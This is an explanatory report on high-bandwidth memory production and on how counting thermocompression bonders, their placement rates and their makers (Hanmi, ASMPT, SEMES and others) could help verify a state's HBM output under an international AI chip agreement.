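# Counting thermocompression bonders to bound a state's output of high-bandwidth memory

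## High-bandwidth memory and the idea of counting the machines that stack it

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of thin memory dies, which are pieces of silicon cut from a wafer, on top of a base die. The memory dies are DRAM (dynamic random-access memory), the ordinary working memory of computers. A packaging plant mounts the finished stack right beside a processor. According to AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026), every major maker of AI chips uses HBM, and it accounts for about half the production cost of an AI chip.

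Manufacturers do most of the stacking with thermocompression (TC) bonders. Asia Business Daily's *Hanmi Semiconductor to Launch Wide TC Bonder* describes these machines as applying heat and pressure to each DRAM die. Because only a few firms build them, counting bonders might help states check one another's compliance with an agreement to limit AI chips. A state that cannot stack its own memory has to buy or smuggle it, and a state's bonders may be easier to count than its memory.

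### Why AI processors need it

An AI processor calculates far faster than ordinary memory can supply it with data. William Wulf and Sally McKee named this gap the "memory wall" in 1994, and it has widened since. According to TrendForce's *Breaking the Memory Wall* (2025), the computing power of GPUs, the most common AI processors, grew 60,000-fold over 20 years, while DRAM bandwidth, the rate at which memory can deliver data, grew 100-fold.

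To produce each new word or piece of a word, a processor running a language model reads the model's weights from memory, along with a growing cache of the conversation so far. *Scaling the Memory Wall* (Patel, Xie and Bennett, 2025) concludes that memory bandwidth, more than arithmetic, limits most of this work. It lists Nvidia's H100 processor as having 80 gigabytes of HBM and a bandwidth of 3 terabytes a second, so reading the whole memory once takes about 27 milliseconds. A module of DDR4, a common type of memory in ordinary computers, delivers at most 25.6 gigabytes a second, according to TrendForce, so reading the same amount of data from one module would take more than three seconds.

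HBM is fast mostly because it has so many connections to the processor. *The Future of Memory* (2025) attributes the limits of ordinary DRAM to the circuit board, which has room for only so many copper traces between memory and processor. An HBM stack sits next to the processor, so its connections are shorter and there are many more of them: 1,024 data lines in HBM3E and 2,048 in its successor, HBM4. At 8 gigabits a second per line, 2,048 lines carry about 2 terabytes a second, which matches the figure for HBM4 in *A Hybrid GPU and Processing-Near-Memory Architecture with Shared DRAM* (2026). No circuit board can hold wiring that dense, so memory and processor sit together on an interposer, a thin layer, usually of silicon, with very fine wiring. Patel and colleagues explain that HBM can occupy only two edges of the processor, because other connections take up the remaining two, so extra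 capacity has to be added vertically.

### From wafer to processor

Memory makers begin producing HBM as they do any DRAM, by printing circuits on a silicon wafer. HBM dies are larger than ordinary DRAM dies of the same capacity because the vertical connections take up area. Patel and colleagues give a density of 0.16 gigabits per square millimetre for HBM3 from the Korean firm SK hynix and 0.296 for its DDR4, so a wafer of HBM holds little more than half as much memory.

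Those vertical connections are the through-silicon vias (TSVs). Machines etch deep, narrow holes into the silicon and fill them with copper by electroplating. *Tackling Key HBM and Advanced Packaging Bottlenecks for the AI Era* (An and Zhao, 2026), written for the equipment maker Applied Materials, describes vias less than 3 micrometres wide and more than ten times as deep as they are wide. Manufacturers then add metal wiring, followed by microbumps, the tiny contacts that connect one die to the next. Most HBM dies need microbumps on both faces, but the top die needs them on only one face and has no TSVs, because nothing sits above it.

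The memory maker then thins the wafer by fixing it to a temporary carrier and grinding away the back until the ends of the vias show. TrendForce gives the final thickness as 30 to 50 micrometres. An and Zhao put it at roughly 1/25 the thickness of conventional DRAM and warn that such thin dies warp and deform easily. After some work on the exposed back face, another machine cuts the wafer into dies.

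Stacking is the first step that uses the bonder, which picks up one die at a time and sets it on the base die or on the last die it placed. A "12-high" stack has 12 DRAM dies above its base and so takes 12 placements. Some makers also use the bonder to form the joints, while others form them afterwards in an oven. At Hot Chips, a chip-design conference, SK hynix reported that its 12-high HBM4 was in production and a 16-high version was going through qualification, according to ServeTheHome's *SK hynix HBM Packaging at Hot Chips 2026* (2026).

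The memory maker tests each finished stack before passing it on, since one faulty stack can waste the expensive interposer beneath it. A packaging plant then attaches several stacks and a processor to the interposer. Before that step, firms can buy, ship and store a stack by itself. This makes HBM easy to hide, but it also allowed the United States to single out HBM for export controls in December 2024, as AI Frontiers points out.

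### Three makers

According to AI Frontiers in February 2026, SK hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States made 97% of HBM wafers. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) puts SK hynix's share of HBM revenue at 50% in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung's at 33% and Micron's at 18% (the shares exceed 100% because of rounding). A year earlier, SK hynix had 64%, Micron 21% and Samsung 15%.

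The remaining 3% of wafers matters more for verification than its size suggests, because a state outside the established supply chain would start there. The Chinese memory maker CXMT already produces an older generation of HBM. According to Counterpoint Research, it held 10% of the DRAM market in the second quarter of 2026, up from 4% a year before. CXMT therefore has plenty of memory wafers, and how much HBM it can make from them depends on the later production steps.

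Researchers who study AI agreements think this concentration makes chip production easier to monitor. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, list the small number of HBM makers among the facts that make it feasible to monitor the production of AI chips. They add that tracking chipmaking equipment as well as chips would strengthen controls on factories. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, thinks it is considerably easier to track new production than to find chips that firms have already sold, though much of that advantage would disappear if the supply chain became less concentrated.

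### What the parties would want to know

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) presents a draft treaty to limit AI chips, under which the parties would locate existing chips, track new ones from the factory and monitor their use. Under such a treaty, each party might declare how much HBM it makes, and the others would want to know whether it makes more than it declared.

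Searching for the stacks themselves is unlikely to work because they are small and easy to move. SK hynix's HBM4 stack measures 12.8 by 11 by 0.775 millimetres, so a million bare stacks would fill about 0.11 cubic metres, the volume of a small refrigerator. According to AI Frontiers, Huawei and other Chinese companies reportedly bought 7 million Samsung stacks in the month between the announcement of the American controls and their start, after Huawei and Baidu had already stockpiled 6 million. Several Taiwanese companies then reportedly got round the controls by attaching HBM loosely to very simple processors, from which buyers in China could easily remove it. Even at HBM4's dimensions, the 13 million stacks would take up only about 1.4 cubic metres without trays and packing.

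A bonder is larger than that. The Datacon 8800 TC advanced, a thermocompression bonder from the Dutch equipment maker Besi, measures 1.6 by 1.2 by 1.88 metres, or about 3.6 cubic metres. Bonders are also far fewer than the stacks they build. Besi lists a maximum output of 1,000 units an hour for this model. At a tenth of that rate, one machine running all year would place enough dies for 73,000 twelve-high stacks.

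The number of bonders should bear a fairly direct relation to the number of HBM stacks, provided that one knows how fast the bonders work and what else they do, because they handle dies one by one at the point where the dies become a stack. Analysts usually quote HBM capacity in terms of TSV equipment, because that is the main thing a DRAM plant has to add before it can make HBM, as Patel and colleagues explain. But this equipment consists of etchers, deposition and plating tools, and grinders, which are common in chip factories of every sort, so a count of them is harder to tie to HBM.

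Counting production machines has a precedent in the Iran nuclear deal. International inspectors were to monitor the places where Iran made and stored centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, and their methods could include counting and numbering items. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, draws on that history to work out how a state might make AI chips in secret. It could declare its machines honestly but under-report their output, keep undeclared machines inside a declared factory, or build a secret factory. A state could hide HBM production in the same ways, and counting bonders helps more against some of them than others.

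### Bound, estimate and warning sign

A count of bonders could be used to set an upper bound on output, to estimate actual output, or to warn of undeclared production. These uses require different evidence, so a count good enough for one may be useless for another.

An upper bound is a figure that output cannot exceed. If a state has N bonders, each can place at most r dies an hour, and each stack contains h DRAM dies, then with 8,760 hours in a year:

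maximum stacks per year = N × r × 8,760 ÷ h

If a hypothetical state has 100 bonders, each able to place at most 100 dies an hour, and makes only 12-high stacks, its output cannot exceed 7.3 million stacks a year. Inspectors can calculate that figure without seeing production records, so under-reported production does not affect it. If the agreement allows 8 million stacks a year, the bonder count alone shows that the state is complying, but if it allows only 5 million, inspectors would need more evidence than the count.

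The rate in this calculation has to be the fastest that the machine can reach on this work. A typical rate would not give a bound, because a factory that runs its machines harder than usual will exceed the result. The calculation limits the number of dies placed, so a bound in stacks holds only for a stated height. The same 100 machines could build more 8-high stacks, 10.95 million, because each contains fewer dies.

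An estimate aims at the true figure. If the bonders in the example do productive work for 70% of the year's hours, and 80% of the stacks they start turn out to work, output is about 4.1 million stacks, a little over half the bound. The estimate is more informative than the bound but easier to get wrong, because it depends on facts from inside the factory, such as running hours, the share of good stacks and the mix of products. The party under inspection controls most of these. The estimate can also err in either direction, so one slightly above the declared output proves little.

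Using bonder counts as a warning sign requires less precise numbers than using them to bound output. If a state buys 60 new bonders while its declared output stays flat, or if bonders arrive at a firm that reports making no HBM, inspectors have a reason to ask questions. The firm may have an innocent explanation, such as replacing old machines, preparing for a new generation of memory or making some other product. Published proposals for verification include visits that could follow up on such a sign. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), for instance, lists inspections to check that chip factories have the manufacturing capacity they claim.

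The bound is the most attractive of these because it does not require trusting the other side's production figures, but it is also the only one that fails completely when its assumptions are wrong. If the state in the example keeps 30 more bonders in a building that inspectors have never seen, its real ceiling is about 9.5 million stacks, not 7.3 million. The bound also fails if other machines can do the work, because a factory could then make more stacks without adding TC bonders. An and Zhao expect future generations of HBM to use hybrid bonding, which joins dies copper to copper without bumps and requires different equipment.

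Overestimating output does less harm than underestimating it. If bonders spend half their time on products other than HBM, a bound that ignores this is twice as high as necessary, but it still holds. A cautious inspector would therefore assume that every machine works full-time on HBM unless there was good evidence otherwise, and would accept a looser bound. Counting machines also misses existing stacks, such as the 13 million that Chinese firms reportedly stockpiled, because it bounds only what a state can produce from the day of the count.

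This approach depends on how many bonders exist, who holds them, how many dies each can place per hour in real HBM production, and what share of the resulting stacks are good. It also depends on what else bonders make and which other machines could replace them. The last question is whether inspectors could locate each bonder and keep track of it after its owner moves or sells it.

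## How a thermocompression bonder builds a memory stack

A bonder's placement rate, the number of dies it can place in an hour, depends mostly on how much of the soldering it does. A bonder that heats, presses and cools each die until the joints are finished takes several seconds per die. It can work much faster if it only fixes the die in place and an oven forms the joints later. HBM makers use both methods, so the same number of bonders can produce quite different numbers of stacks.

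### One bonding cycle

The memory dies reach the bonder as a thinned wafer, already cut apart and held on sticky tape. The base dies are still joined in a whole wafer. A stage holds this base wafer while the bonder builds several hundred stacks on it. A gantry, which is a beam above the stage, carries the bond head. The head contains a heater and grips one die at a time by suction.

When the bonder forms the joints itself, it repeats these steps for every die:

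1. A pick tool lifts a die off the tape and flips it so that its solder-tipped bumps face down, and the bond head takes hold of it.
2. Cameras find reference marks on the die and on its target, and the machine corrects the die's position and angle.
3. The head lowers the die until its bumps touch the pads beneath.
4. The heater melts the solder while the head presses down.
5. The head holds the die flat while the solder spreads over the pads.
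6. The head cools until the solder has set.
7. The head lets go and returns for the next die.

*Advanced Packaging Part 3* (Patel 2022) compares this with the ordinary flip-chip process, in which a fast machine places the dies and an oven then heats the whole assembly. The materials expand by different amounts in the oven, which can warp the assembly. A TC bonder heats the die from above, so little else gets hot, and its force keeps the die level and the gap beneath it even. *Thermocompression Bonding with Active Oxide Removal* (Eitan), a white paper for the equipment maker ASMPT, gives the company's Firebird bonder a force range of 0.1 to 300 newtons. A force of 300 newtons is about the weight of 30 kilograms, and the bonder applies it to a die the size of a fingernail.

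Makers arrange these parts in different ways. In some bonders the head moves only up and down, and a shuttle brings each die to it. The equipment maker Kulicke & Soffa (2016), in *TCB Process Options to Achieve the Lowest Cost*, describes a head that also moves sideways and collects the die itself, which avoids a handover. In its dual-head model, two such heads share one supply of dies. A head spends most of each cycle heating up or cooling down, so adding another can nearly double a machine's output. Inspectors would therefore need to know how many heads each machine has.

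### Where the seconds go

Kulicke & Soffa broke down the cycle time for one process in which the bonder forms the joints. Heating took 40% of the time and cooling 31%. Movement, handling and alignment took the other 29%, including only 5% for alignment. Although the bond head could heat up by as much as 350 °C a second and cool by only about 125 °C a second, heating probably took longer because it includes the time the head holds the die at full temperature.

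Engineers have therefore sped up bonding most by narrowing the range of temperatures the head cycles through. In this process, the plastic film covering the bumps turns sticky when warm, so the head used to have to cool to 80 °C before picking up another die. Kulicke & Soffa developed a way to hand dies over at 150 °C. This raised the output of a two-head machine from 1,236 dies an hour to 1,726, cutting the time each head spent on a die from 5.8 seconds to 4.2.

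The same slides give an example without the film, where the bumps need a coat of flux, a chemical that cleans the metal, before soldering. Dipping each die in flux added more than half a second and again forced the head to cool to about 80 °C, for a total of 6.9 seconds per die. When the machine printed the flux onto the target instead, the head's temperature swing fell from over 200 °C to about 120 °C, and the time per die fell to 4.8 seconds. With two heads, those times correspond to roughly 1,000 and 1,500 dies an hour.

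These gains of 40% or more, within a single maker's product range, came from changes to the process and to how the machine handles dies. An inspector cannot tell how fast a bonder works from its model number alone.

### Stacking with a film

Samsung and Micron use thermocompression with non-conductive film (TC-NCF). The film is an insulating adhesive. *Machine-learning based methodologies for 3d x-ray measurement* (2021) describes a small-scale version of the process. The researchers made memory dies with solder-capped copper bumps 20 micrometres wide, spaced 40 micrometres apart. They thinned the wafer to 50 micrometres, laminated the film over the bumps, cut the wafer into dies and stacked the dies with a thermocompression bonder.

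As the head presses and heats each die, the film softens and flows around the bumps, the solder melts onto the pads below, and the film hardens. One pass forms the joints and fills the gap. According to Hsu (2025), in *Advancements in HBM Process Technology*, each layer must be heated above 300 °C under high stress, which lengthens the cycle. At 5.8 seconds a cycle, a 12-high stack takes about 70 seconds of one head's time.

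The film also solves a problem with building a stack one joint at a time. Garrou (2018), in *IFTLE 370 3D-ASIP Part 3*, reports a talk in which Tom Strothmann of Kulicke & Soffa explained that heat from the bond head passes through the thin silicon into the die below and, without a film, can remelt the joints there. The head is no longer holding that lower die flat, so the die returns to its natural bent shape and the gaps in the stack become uneven. Hardened film locks each gap in place. However, the film's thickness has to be exactly right, or it traps particles or leaves voids, and large dies with many bumps may need high force.

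A faster variant splits bonding into two steps. The bonder warms the film just enough to tack each die in place, and a separate press later heats and compresses the whole stack, or several stacks together. Strothmann estimated that tacking could raise the rate for 4-high stacks from 1,700 dies an hour to 3,500. This is plausible because, without heating and cooling, the 5.8-second cycle would shrink to about 1.7 seconds, and two heads would place a little over 4,000 dies an hour. Tacking still needs some heat, so the real rate would be lower.

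3D InCites' *IFTLE 420 Low Loss NCF and Laser Assisted TCB* (2019) describes a pair of machines built on this principle. The first has two heads on one gantry and attaches film-covered dies at low temperature and pressure. The second presses each attached die with a transparent quartz tool while a laser heats the die through the quartz. In a factory that works this way, the final press or laser machine may limit output more than the bonder does. Hsu describes current film production as full compression at every layer, so Samsung and Micron probably do not normally use tacking. But a state that wanted more HBM from a fixed number of bonders could adopt it, if it could obtain the presses.

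### Stacking with an oven

SK hynix also used the film for its early HBM, but says it switched with HBM2E, the third generation, to a process called MR-MUF (mass reflow with moulded underfill). *A Study on the Advanced Chip to Wafer Stack* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2023), a paper by SK hynix engineers, sets out the steps for an 8-high stack. A machine dips each memory die in flux and sets it on the stack without pressing. Once all eight are in place, the whole assembly goes through an oven, where every joint forms at once. A liquid moulding compound then fills the gaps and encloses the stack.

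The main attraction was better cooling. TC-NCF limits how many bumps a die can have, because pressing hard on a die with many bumps can crack it and stops the film from flowing properly. Without that pressure, SK hynix could add metal bumps that only carry heat away. Lee and colleagues measured memory dies running 14 °C cooler on average than in a comparable stack made with film. The process is also faster, since one pass through the oven replaces a slow bonding cycle for every layer. SK hynix credits it with a threefold gain in productivity, though that figure is not a placement rate.

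SK hynix has kept buying TC bonders, although published accounts seem to disagree about whether it needs them. Patel and colleagues write that the company managed to "sidestep" thermocompression bonding by finding other ways to control warpage. But they also write that it depended on bonders from the Korean firm Hanmi, and that its HBM shipments would have stopped within months without Hanmi's maintenance. In June 2026, TrendForce reported that SK hynix had ordered HBM4 bonders from Hanmi. The Korean press estimated the order at about 15 machines.

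"Thermocompression bonding" can mean a way of forming joints or a type of machine. SK hynix forms the final joints in an oven, but it still needs the machine to place each die accurately. To fit twelve dies into the same height as eight, SK hynix made each die 40% thinner, and such thin dies warp too much to lie loose until they reach the oven. In the version it calls Advanced MR-MUF, the machine therefore also applies a brief burst of high heat to each die as it stacks it. The heat fuses the bumps to thin pads on the die below, and these connections hold the upper die flat until the oven completes the joints. Hsu describes the same step as thermocompression at low temperature and low stress, and says SK hynix adopted TC bonding in MR-MUF with its 12-high products.

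SK hynix's bonders thus in effect tack each die in place. This should take less time per die than TC-NCF, because the head does not have to hold the die while a film flows and hardens. DKSH's *HANMI*, a distributor's catalogue page, lists some Hanmi models for bonding with film and others for "low force bonding", with four heads and "quadruple" productivity. The low-force models look well suited to SK hynix's process, although the catalogue does not name the buyers.

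The steps that Lee and colleagues describe may not require a TC bonder for 8-high stacks, since the machine neither presses the dies nor melts the solder. A sufficiently accurate flip-chip bonder might be enough. If so, a count of TC bonders could bound 12-high production by this method but miss some 8-high production.

### Published placement rates

TC bonding was once too slow for mass production. *High-accuracy narrow-pitch bonding of 3D ICs using thermocompression* (imec, 2015) says that traditional approaches took more than a minute per die. imec, a Belgian research centre, and Besi then demonstrated more than 1,000 dies an hour on Besi's two-head 8800 TC, or about 7 seconds per die for each head. They bonded the dies onto a whole wafer, as is done in HBM production.

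The table lists the public figures for TC bonders. The last column is calculated from the hourly rate, or the hourly rate from the last column. This calculation applies only where the number of heads is clear.

| Year | Source | Machine and process | Dies per hour | Seconds per die, each head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2015 | imec | Traditional TC bonding | Under 60 per head | Over 60 |
| 2015 | imec | Besi 8800 TC, two heads, dies onto a wafer | Over 1,000 | About 7 |
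| 2016 | Kulicke & Soffa | Two heads, die dipped in flux | About 1,000 | 6.9 |
| 2016 | Kulicke & Soffa | Two heads, flux printed on target | About 1,500 | 4.8 |
| 2016 | Kulicke & Soffa | Two heads, film, handover at 80 °C | 1,236 | 5.8 |
| 2016 | Kulicke & Soffa | Two heads, film, handover at 150 °C | 1,726 | 4.2 |
| 2018 | Garrou | Film, 4-high, joints formed layer by layer | 1,700 | – |
| 2018 | Garrou | Film, 4-high, tacking only (projection) | 3,500 | – |
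| 2022 | Patel | Advanced TC bonders in general | 500 to 1,000 | – |

Most of these numbers come from demonstrations or projections by companies that sell bonders, so bonders in HBM factories probably run more slowly. Patel's lower range may be closer to everyday use, but it covers TC bonders for all purposes, including processors, and he warns that speeds vary widely with the accuracy required. He puts advanced flip-chip bonders at 3,000 to 10,000 dies an hour. They are much faster because an oven does the soldering.

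No maker appears to have published an hourly rate for the machines that build HBM3E or HBM4. Hanmi began producing its TC Bonder 4 for HBM4 in 2025, and Asia Business Daily's *Hanmi Semiconductor Begins Production of 'TC Bonder 4' for HBM4* reports that it performs dramatically better than earlier models. *Hanmi targets 2027 Wide TC Bonder launch, expands 2.5D AI chip packaging* (Chiang, 2026) describes the same machine on display in October 2026. ASMPT claims in its white paper that new bond heads will heat and cool faster, but it gives no placement rate. DKSH describes the productivity of Hanmi's four-head models as "quadruple" but gives no baseline.

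The rates could have risen or fallen since 2018. Extra heads and faster heaters speed a machine up, while thinner dies and finer alignment may slow it down. An upper bound has to allow for the fast case. At the projected tacking speed, each head of a two-head machine spends about 2 seconds on a die, so a four-head machine could place 7,000 dies an hour if its heads did not interfere with one another. This is about seven times the rate imec and Besi demonstrated in 2015. The placement rate is therefore a large source of uncertainty in the bound until someone measures a current machine.

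### Thinner dies and taller stacks

A finished stack must be no taller than the processor beside it. The standards body JEDEC long limited the height to 720 micrometres and then raised the limit only to 775, so most of the room for extra layers has to come from thinner dies and narrower gaps between them. The 8-high stack that Lee and colleagues built had gaps of 15 micrometres. Samsung reduced the gaps to 7 micrometres for its 12-high HBM3E. Hsu expects 16-high HBM4 to have gaps of around 5 micrometres and dies 20 to 25 micrometres thick.

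A plate's stiffness is proportional to the cube of its thickness, so a 25-micrometre die is eight times as flexible as a 50-micrometre one. The metal and insulating layers on the die's two faces pull unequally and bend it. According to Strothmann's talk, even a 50-micrometre die can bow by up to 40 micrometres when it is 9 millimetres square, which is several times the size of the gaps it now has to fit into.

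If a die bends away from the next die in the stack, the solder may not reach the pad. Lee and colleagues found that all the joints in their stacks formed reliably if the dies warped by no more than 20 micrometres in either direction. They raised this limit to 30 micrometres by changing the order in which the machine placed the dies. Neighbouring dies on a wafer tend to bend the same way, so their warpage adds up when they are stacked together. Mixing dies from different parts of the wafer cancels some of it. To control warpage in thinner dies, SK hynix used the burst of heat, while TC-NCF relies on the force of the head and the hardened film.

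Alignment also has to improve as the connections move closer together. Kulicke & Soffa specified its 2015 bonder as accurate to within 2 micrometres after bonding. Spirox's *Flip Chip Bonder (CoW)* gives the same figure for a machine from the Japanese maker Toray Engineering. DKSH also gives it for Hanmi's film models, with 1.5 micrometres as an option on the low-force ones. Eitan expects ASMPT's machines to improve from under 2 micrometres to under 0.8 for the next generation of HBM. The Firebird can set the angle of a large die to within 0.01 degrees, but an error of that size would still move the corners of a die as big as SK hynix's HBM4 stack by about 1.5 micrometres.

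Narrow gaps also make flux a problem, because its residue is hard to wash out and obstructs the material that fills the gap. Solder will not stick to oxidised metal, so fluxless bonders remove the oxide with a gas or plasma. Formic acid vapour turns the oxide into a salt, which can remain as crystals and cause voids unless the factory adds a cleaning step. ASMPT instead treats the die and its target with a hydrogen plasma inside the bonder, which leaves only water vapour. Eitan reports a 16-high sample made this way with a major HBM supplier, within the 775-micrometre limit. ASMPT sells the plasma version, so its comparison with formic acid is not impartial.

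Fluxless bonding could raise or lower the placement rate. It removes the need for the flux dip and its associated cooling, but removing the oxide also takes time. Inspectors would still have to count the same type of machine, since a fluxless model is still a TC bonder. HBM makers have not committed to fluxless bonding yet. According to TrendForce, SK hynix plans to keep its existing process for 12-high and 16-high HBM4 and HBM4E, and sees hybrid bonding as the preferred next step. TrendForce (2025) also reports that Hanmi's chairman considers TC bonders sufficient for HBM4 and HBM5 now that JEDEC has relaxed the height limit. Hanmi has an obvious interest in that view, though it is also developing fluxless and hybrid machines.

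Older bonders may not be able to build the newest stacks. Kulicke & Soffa's specification for the end of 2016 covered dies thicker than 30 micrometres, which excludes the 20-to-25-micrometre dies that Hsu expects in 16-high HBM4. Patel and colleagues report that even a batch of ASMPT bonders that SK hynix ordered in autumn 2024 did not work for its 12-high HBM3E. Such machines might still make 8-high stacks, so inspectors would have to count them when bounding total HBM output. Inspectors could exclude them from a bound on the tallest stacks if they had good evidence that the machines could not be upgraded.

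## Who makes the bonders and who buys them

Eight established firms make TC bonders that can stack memory. Hanmi Semiconductor, Hanwha Semitech and SEMES are South Korean, Shinkawa and Toray Engineering are Japanese, and Besi is Dutch. ASMPT and Kulicke & Soffa are based in Singapore, though Kulicke & Soffa began as an American company. Press reports from 2024 to 2026 name all of these firms except Besi and Kulicke & Soffa as suppliers of TC bonders to SK hynix, Samsung or Micron, so the sales records of those six should cover nearly all the bonders used to build HBM outside China.

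### Hanmi's lead

Hanmi, based in Incheon, began developing an HBM bonder with SK hynix in 2015 (박 2026, *한미반도체, 3분기 영업익 34% 증가…SK하이닉스 감사패도*). Its 2017 dual bonder was about twice as productive as earlier machines. Hanmi now makes bonders for both film-based stacking and MR-MUF, so it could supply any of the three big memory makers, but its HBM customers are SK hynix and Micron. Its machines for HBM4 are the TC Bonder 4 and an upgrade, the TC Bonder 4.5 Griffin. Hanmi reportedly optimised the Griffin for SK hynix's production lines (장 2026, *한미반도체, SK하이닉스와 442억원 규모 HBM4용 TC본더 공급 계약*).

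Hanmi's sales across all products reached 181 billion won in the third quarter of 2026, with an operating margin of 50.2%. (A billion won is worth about $0.7 million.) That margin suggests its customers have few alternatives, and it gives other firms a strong reason to enter the market. Hanmi is also short of capacity. *Hanmi Semiconductor speeds up HBM tool output and plants US flag* (Hsiao, 2026) reports the company's warning that demand for its machines could exceed supply from 2027. In August 2026, Hanmi announced that it would buy another factory.

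Hanmi publicised the best-known market shares, which come from the research firm TechInsights. The Asia Business Daily's *Hanmi Semiconductor Secures 71% Global Market Share in TC Bonders This Year* (2025) puts Hanmi's share of HBM bonder revenue at 71.2% for the first three quarters of 2025. SEMES had 13.1%, and ASMPT and Yamaha Robotics (which includes Shinkawa) had 5.6% each. Press reports often credit Hanmi with a 90% share, a figure that covers only bonders for HBM3E.

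Hanmi's 71.2% amounted to $247.7 million, which puts the whole market at about $348 million over those nine months. Makers outside the top four, including Hanwha, together account for about $16 million of that. Yet Hanwha's HBM bonder sales for all of 2025 exceeded 90 billion won (고, 2026, *한화세미텍, 김진우 신임 대표 내정... 반도체 장비 확장 가속*), or about $61 million at the exchange rate in the TechInsights figures. Both figures can be right only if Hanwha booked roughly three-quarters of its annual sales in the last quarter, which seems unlikely, since it had already won 80.5 billion won of orders by May. TechInsights may have recorded Hanwha's sales late or missed some of them.

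Even accurate revenue shares would be a poor guide to who built the machines now in use, because one year's revenue excludes bonders that were sold earlier and may still be stacking memory. In December 2025, about half of the roughly 50 bonders that SK hynix was using for HBM4 came from ASMPT, according to TrendForce's *SK hynix Reportedly Places HBM4 TC Bonder Order With ASMPT* (2025), but ASMPT's share of that year's revenue was only 5.6%.

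### The other Korean makers

Hanwha Semitech, part of the Hanwha conglomerate, is the newest of the established makers. It was called Hanwha Precision Machinery until February 2025. The Asia Business Daily's *Supplied to SK Hynix HBM Lines* describes its main product as the chip mounter, a machine that places components on circuit boards, which it has made for 36 years. It also makes flip-chip bonders. It began developing a TC bonder in 2020 and sold its first ones, to SK hynix, in March 2025. Its TC bonder model is the SFM5 Expert.

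By late 2026 Hanwha had an established business in TC bonders. The bonders returned the company to profit in the second quarter, according to Fan's *Hanwha Semitech expands packaging tools as TCB turns profitable* (2026). Its third-quarter revenue from chipmaking equipment was 115.2% higher than a year before, and in November it named as its next chief executive the head of business operations, who had led its expansion in TC bonders. It still trails its older rival, Hanmi, which was pulling ahead as orders for HBM4 bonders recovered, according to an August report in DIGITIMES's *News tagged Hanmi* (2026).

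SEMES, Samsung's equipment subsidiary, makes bonders for Samsung's film process. It used to supply fewer of Samsung's TC bonders than Toray or Shinkawa did. The Asia Business Daily's *'Behind the HBM Competition, Their Own War'... TC Bonder Equipment Companies Clash* reports that SEMES's share grew after it adapted its machines to the film process, and that Samsung has a long-standing policy of buying more domestic equipment. SEMES aimed to sell more than 250 billion won of TC bonders in 2024, up from about 100 billion won in 2023, according to TrendForce's *Rising HBM Production by Samsung and SK Hynix Energizes Korea's TC Bonder* (2024).

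### Makers outside Korea

Shinkawa has sold HBM bonders to both Samsung and Micron. Noh (2024) reports in *ASMPT supplies demo TC bonder to Micron* that Shinkawa was struggling in mid-2024 to keep up with orders from its largest customer, so Micron took on Hanmi as a second supplier. Noh does not name that customer, but it was probably Samsung. Toray Engineering's only known HBM customer is Samsung. Toray was not among TechInsights's top four, so it had at most 4.5% of the market in early and mid-2025. Its position in late 2026 is unclear.

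ASMPT has the widest reach of the bonder makers outside Korea. It sells the Firebird bonder and supplies SK hynix. In 2024 it lent Micron a demonstration machine while the two firms developed a bonder for HBM4. ASMPT says it was the first to win orders from several customers for bonders to build 12-high HBM4, according to the investment app Longport, which also reports that Samsung was considering ASMPT's equipment.

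Accounts differ on how well the ASMPT bonders that SK hynix ordered in autumn 2024 worked. Patel and colleagues reported that the machines failed on 12-high HBM3E. But TrendForce, citing the Korean trade paper The Elec, writes that SK hynix credits the order, for dozens of machines, with helping it mass-produce HBM3E. Both could be true if the machines had early faults that ASMPT later fixed. In that case, an inspector who left them out of a bound on 12-high stacks because of the reported failure would have set the bound too low.

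Besi's 8800 TC and Kulicke & Soffa's two-head machines can stack dies, but it is unclear which HBM makers, if any, use them in production. Besi is better known for hybrid bonders. Inspectors would still need both firms' sales records, because a state looking for bonders outside the usual channels might try makers that the large memory firms do not use.

### How the buyers' suppliers changed

The table shows who supplied TC bonders to the three main HBM makers. The entries for 2026 are the least certain, because the makers do not publish supplier lists.

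| Buyer | Mid-2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SK hynix | Hanmi; by some accounts also ASMPT and Hanwha | Hanmi, ASMPT, Hanwha | Hanmi, ASMPT, Hanwha |
| Samsung | Shinkawa, Toray, SEMES | The same, as far as is known; Hanmi under consideration | SEMES; ASMPT reportedly under evaluation; Japanese makers' position unclear |
| Micron | Shinkawa, Hanmi; ASMPT demonstration machine | Hanmi, with large new orders | Hanmi; position of the others unclear |

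SK hynix changed its suppliers the most. TrendForce reported in December 2025 that Hanmi was SK hynix's only supplier of HBM bonders until ASMPT joined in late 2024, followed by Hanwha in early 2025. But TrendForce had already listed both companies as suppliers in June 2024, and Noh wrote that month that ASMPT had sold TC bonders to SK hynix. The later account fits better with Hanwha's history, since Hanwha did not sell a TC bonder until 2025. ASMPT may have delivered a few machines before its large order.

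Micron began buying from Hanmi with a 22.6 billion won contract in April 2024, according to TrendForce's *Hanmi Semiconductor to Launch 2.5D TC Bonders, Eyeing Strong Growth in 2024-26* (2024). Micron gave Hanmi a "Top Supplier" award in 2025, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Hanmi Semiconductor Achieves Record-High Sales in 2025* (2026).

Samsung had three bonder suppliers in 2024 and was shifting orders to its subsidiary SEMES. It had avoided Hanmi since a 2011 patent dispute between Hanmi and SEMES. *The TC Bonder Drama* (Wang, 2025) reports that the two sides had settled their differences and that Samsung was considering Hanmi's bonders to help with its poor HBM3E yields. Hanmi won an order from Samsung Electro-Mechanics in October 2026, but that company was expanding its production of chip substrates, not memory.

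### The dispute between Hanmi and SK hynix

On 14 March 2025 SK hynix signed a contract with Hanwha for 21 billion won of TC bonders for new 12-high HBM3E lines. Hanwha called the contract small. Three days later Hanmi's head, Kwak Dong-shin, said that Hanwha's technology was well behind Hanmi's and that Hanwha would end up with only minor orders. SK hynix then ordered more, and Hanwha's total had almost quadrupled by May.

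Hanmi responded in April, when, according to Wang, it raised its prices for SK hynix by 25–28%, started charging for maintenance that had been free, and withdrew its engineers from SK hynix's HBM line in Icheon. TrendForce puts the number of engineers at about 60 and says many observers saw the move as a protest against SK hynix's order from Hanwha. Wang also gives a commercial explanation. Micron had just placed a large order with Hanmi, and its film process needs more expensive machines, so Hanmi may have wanted to raise its other prices to match and move its staff to the more profitable customer.

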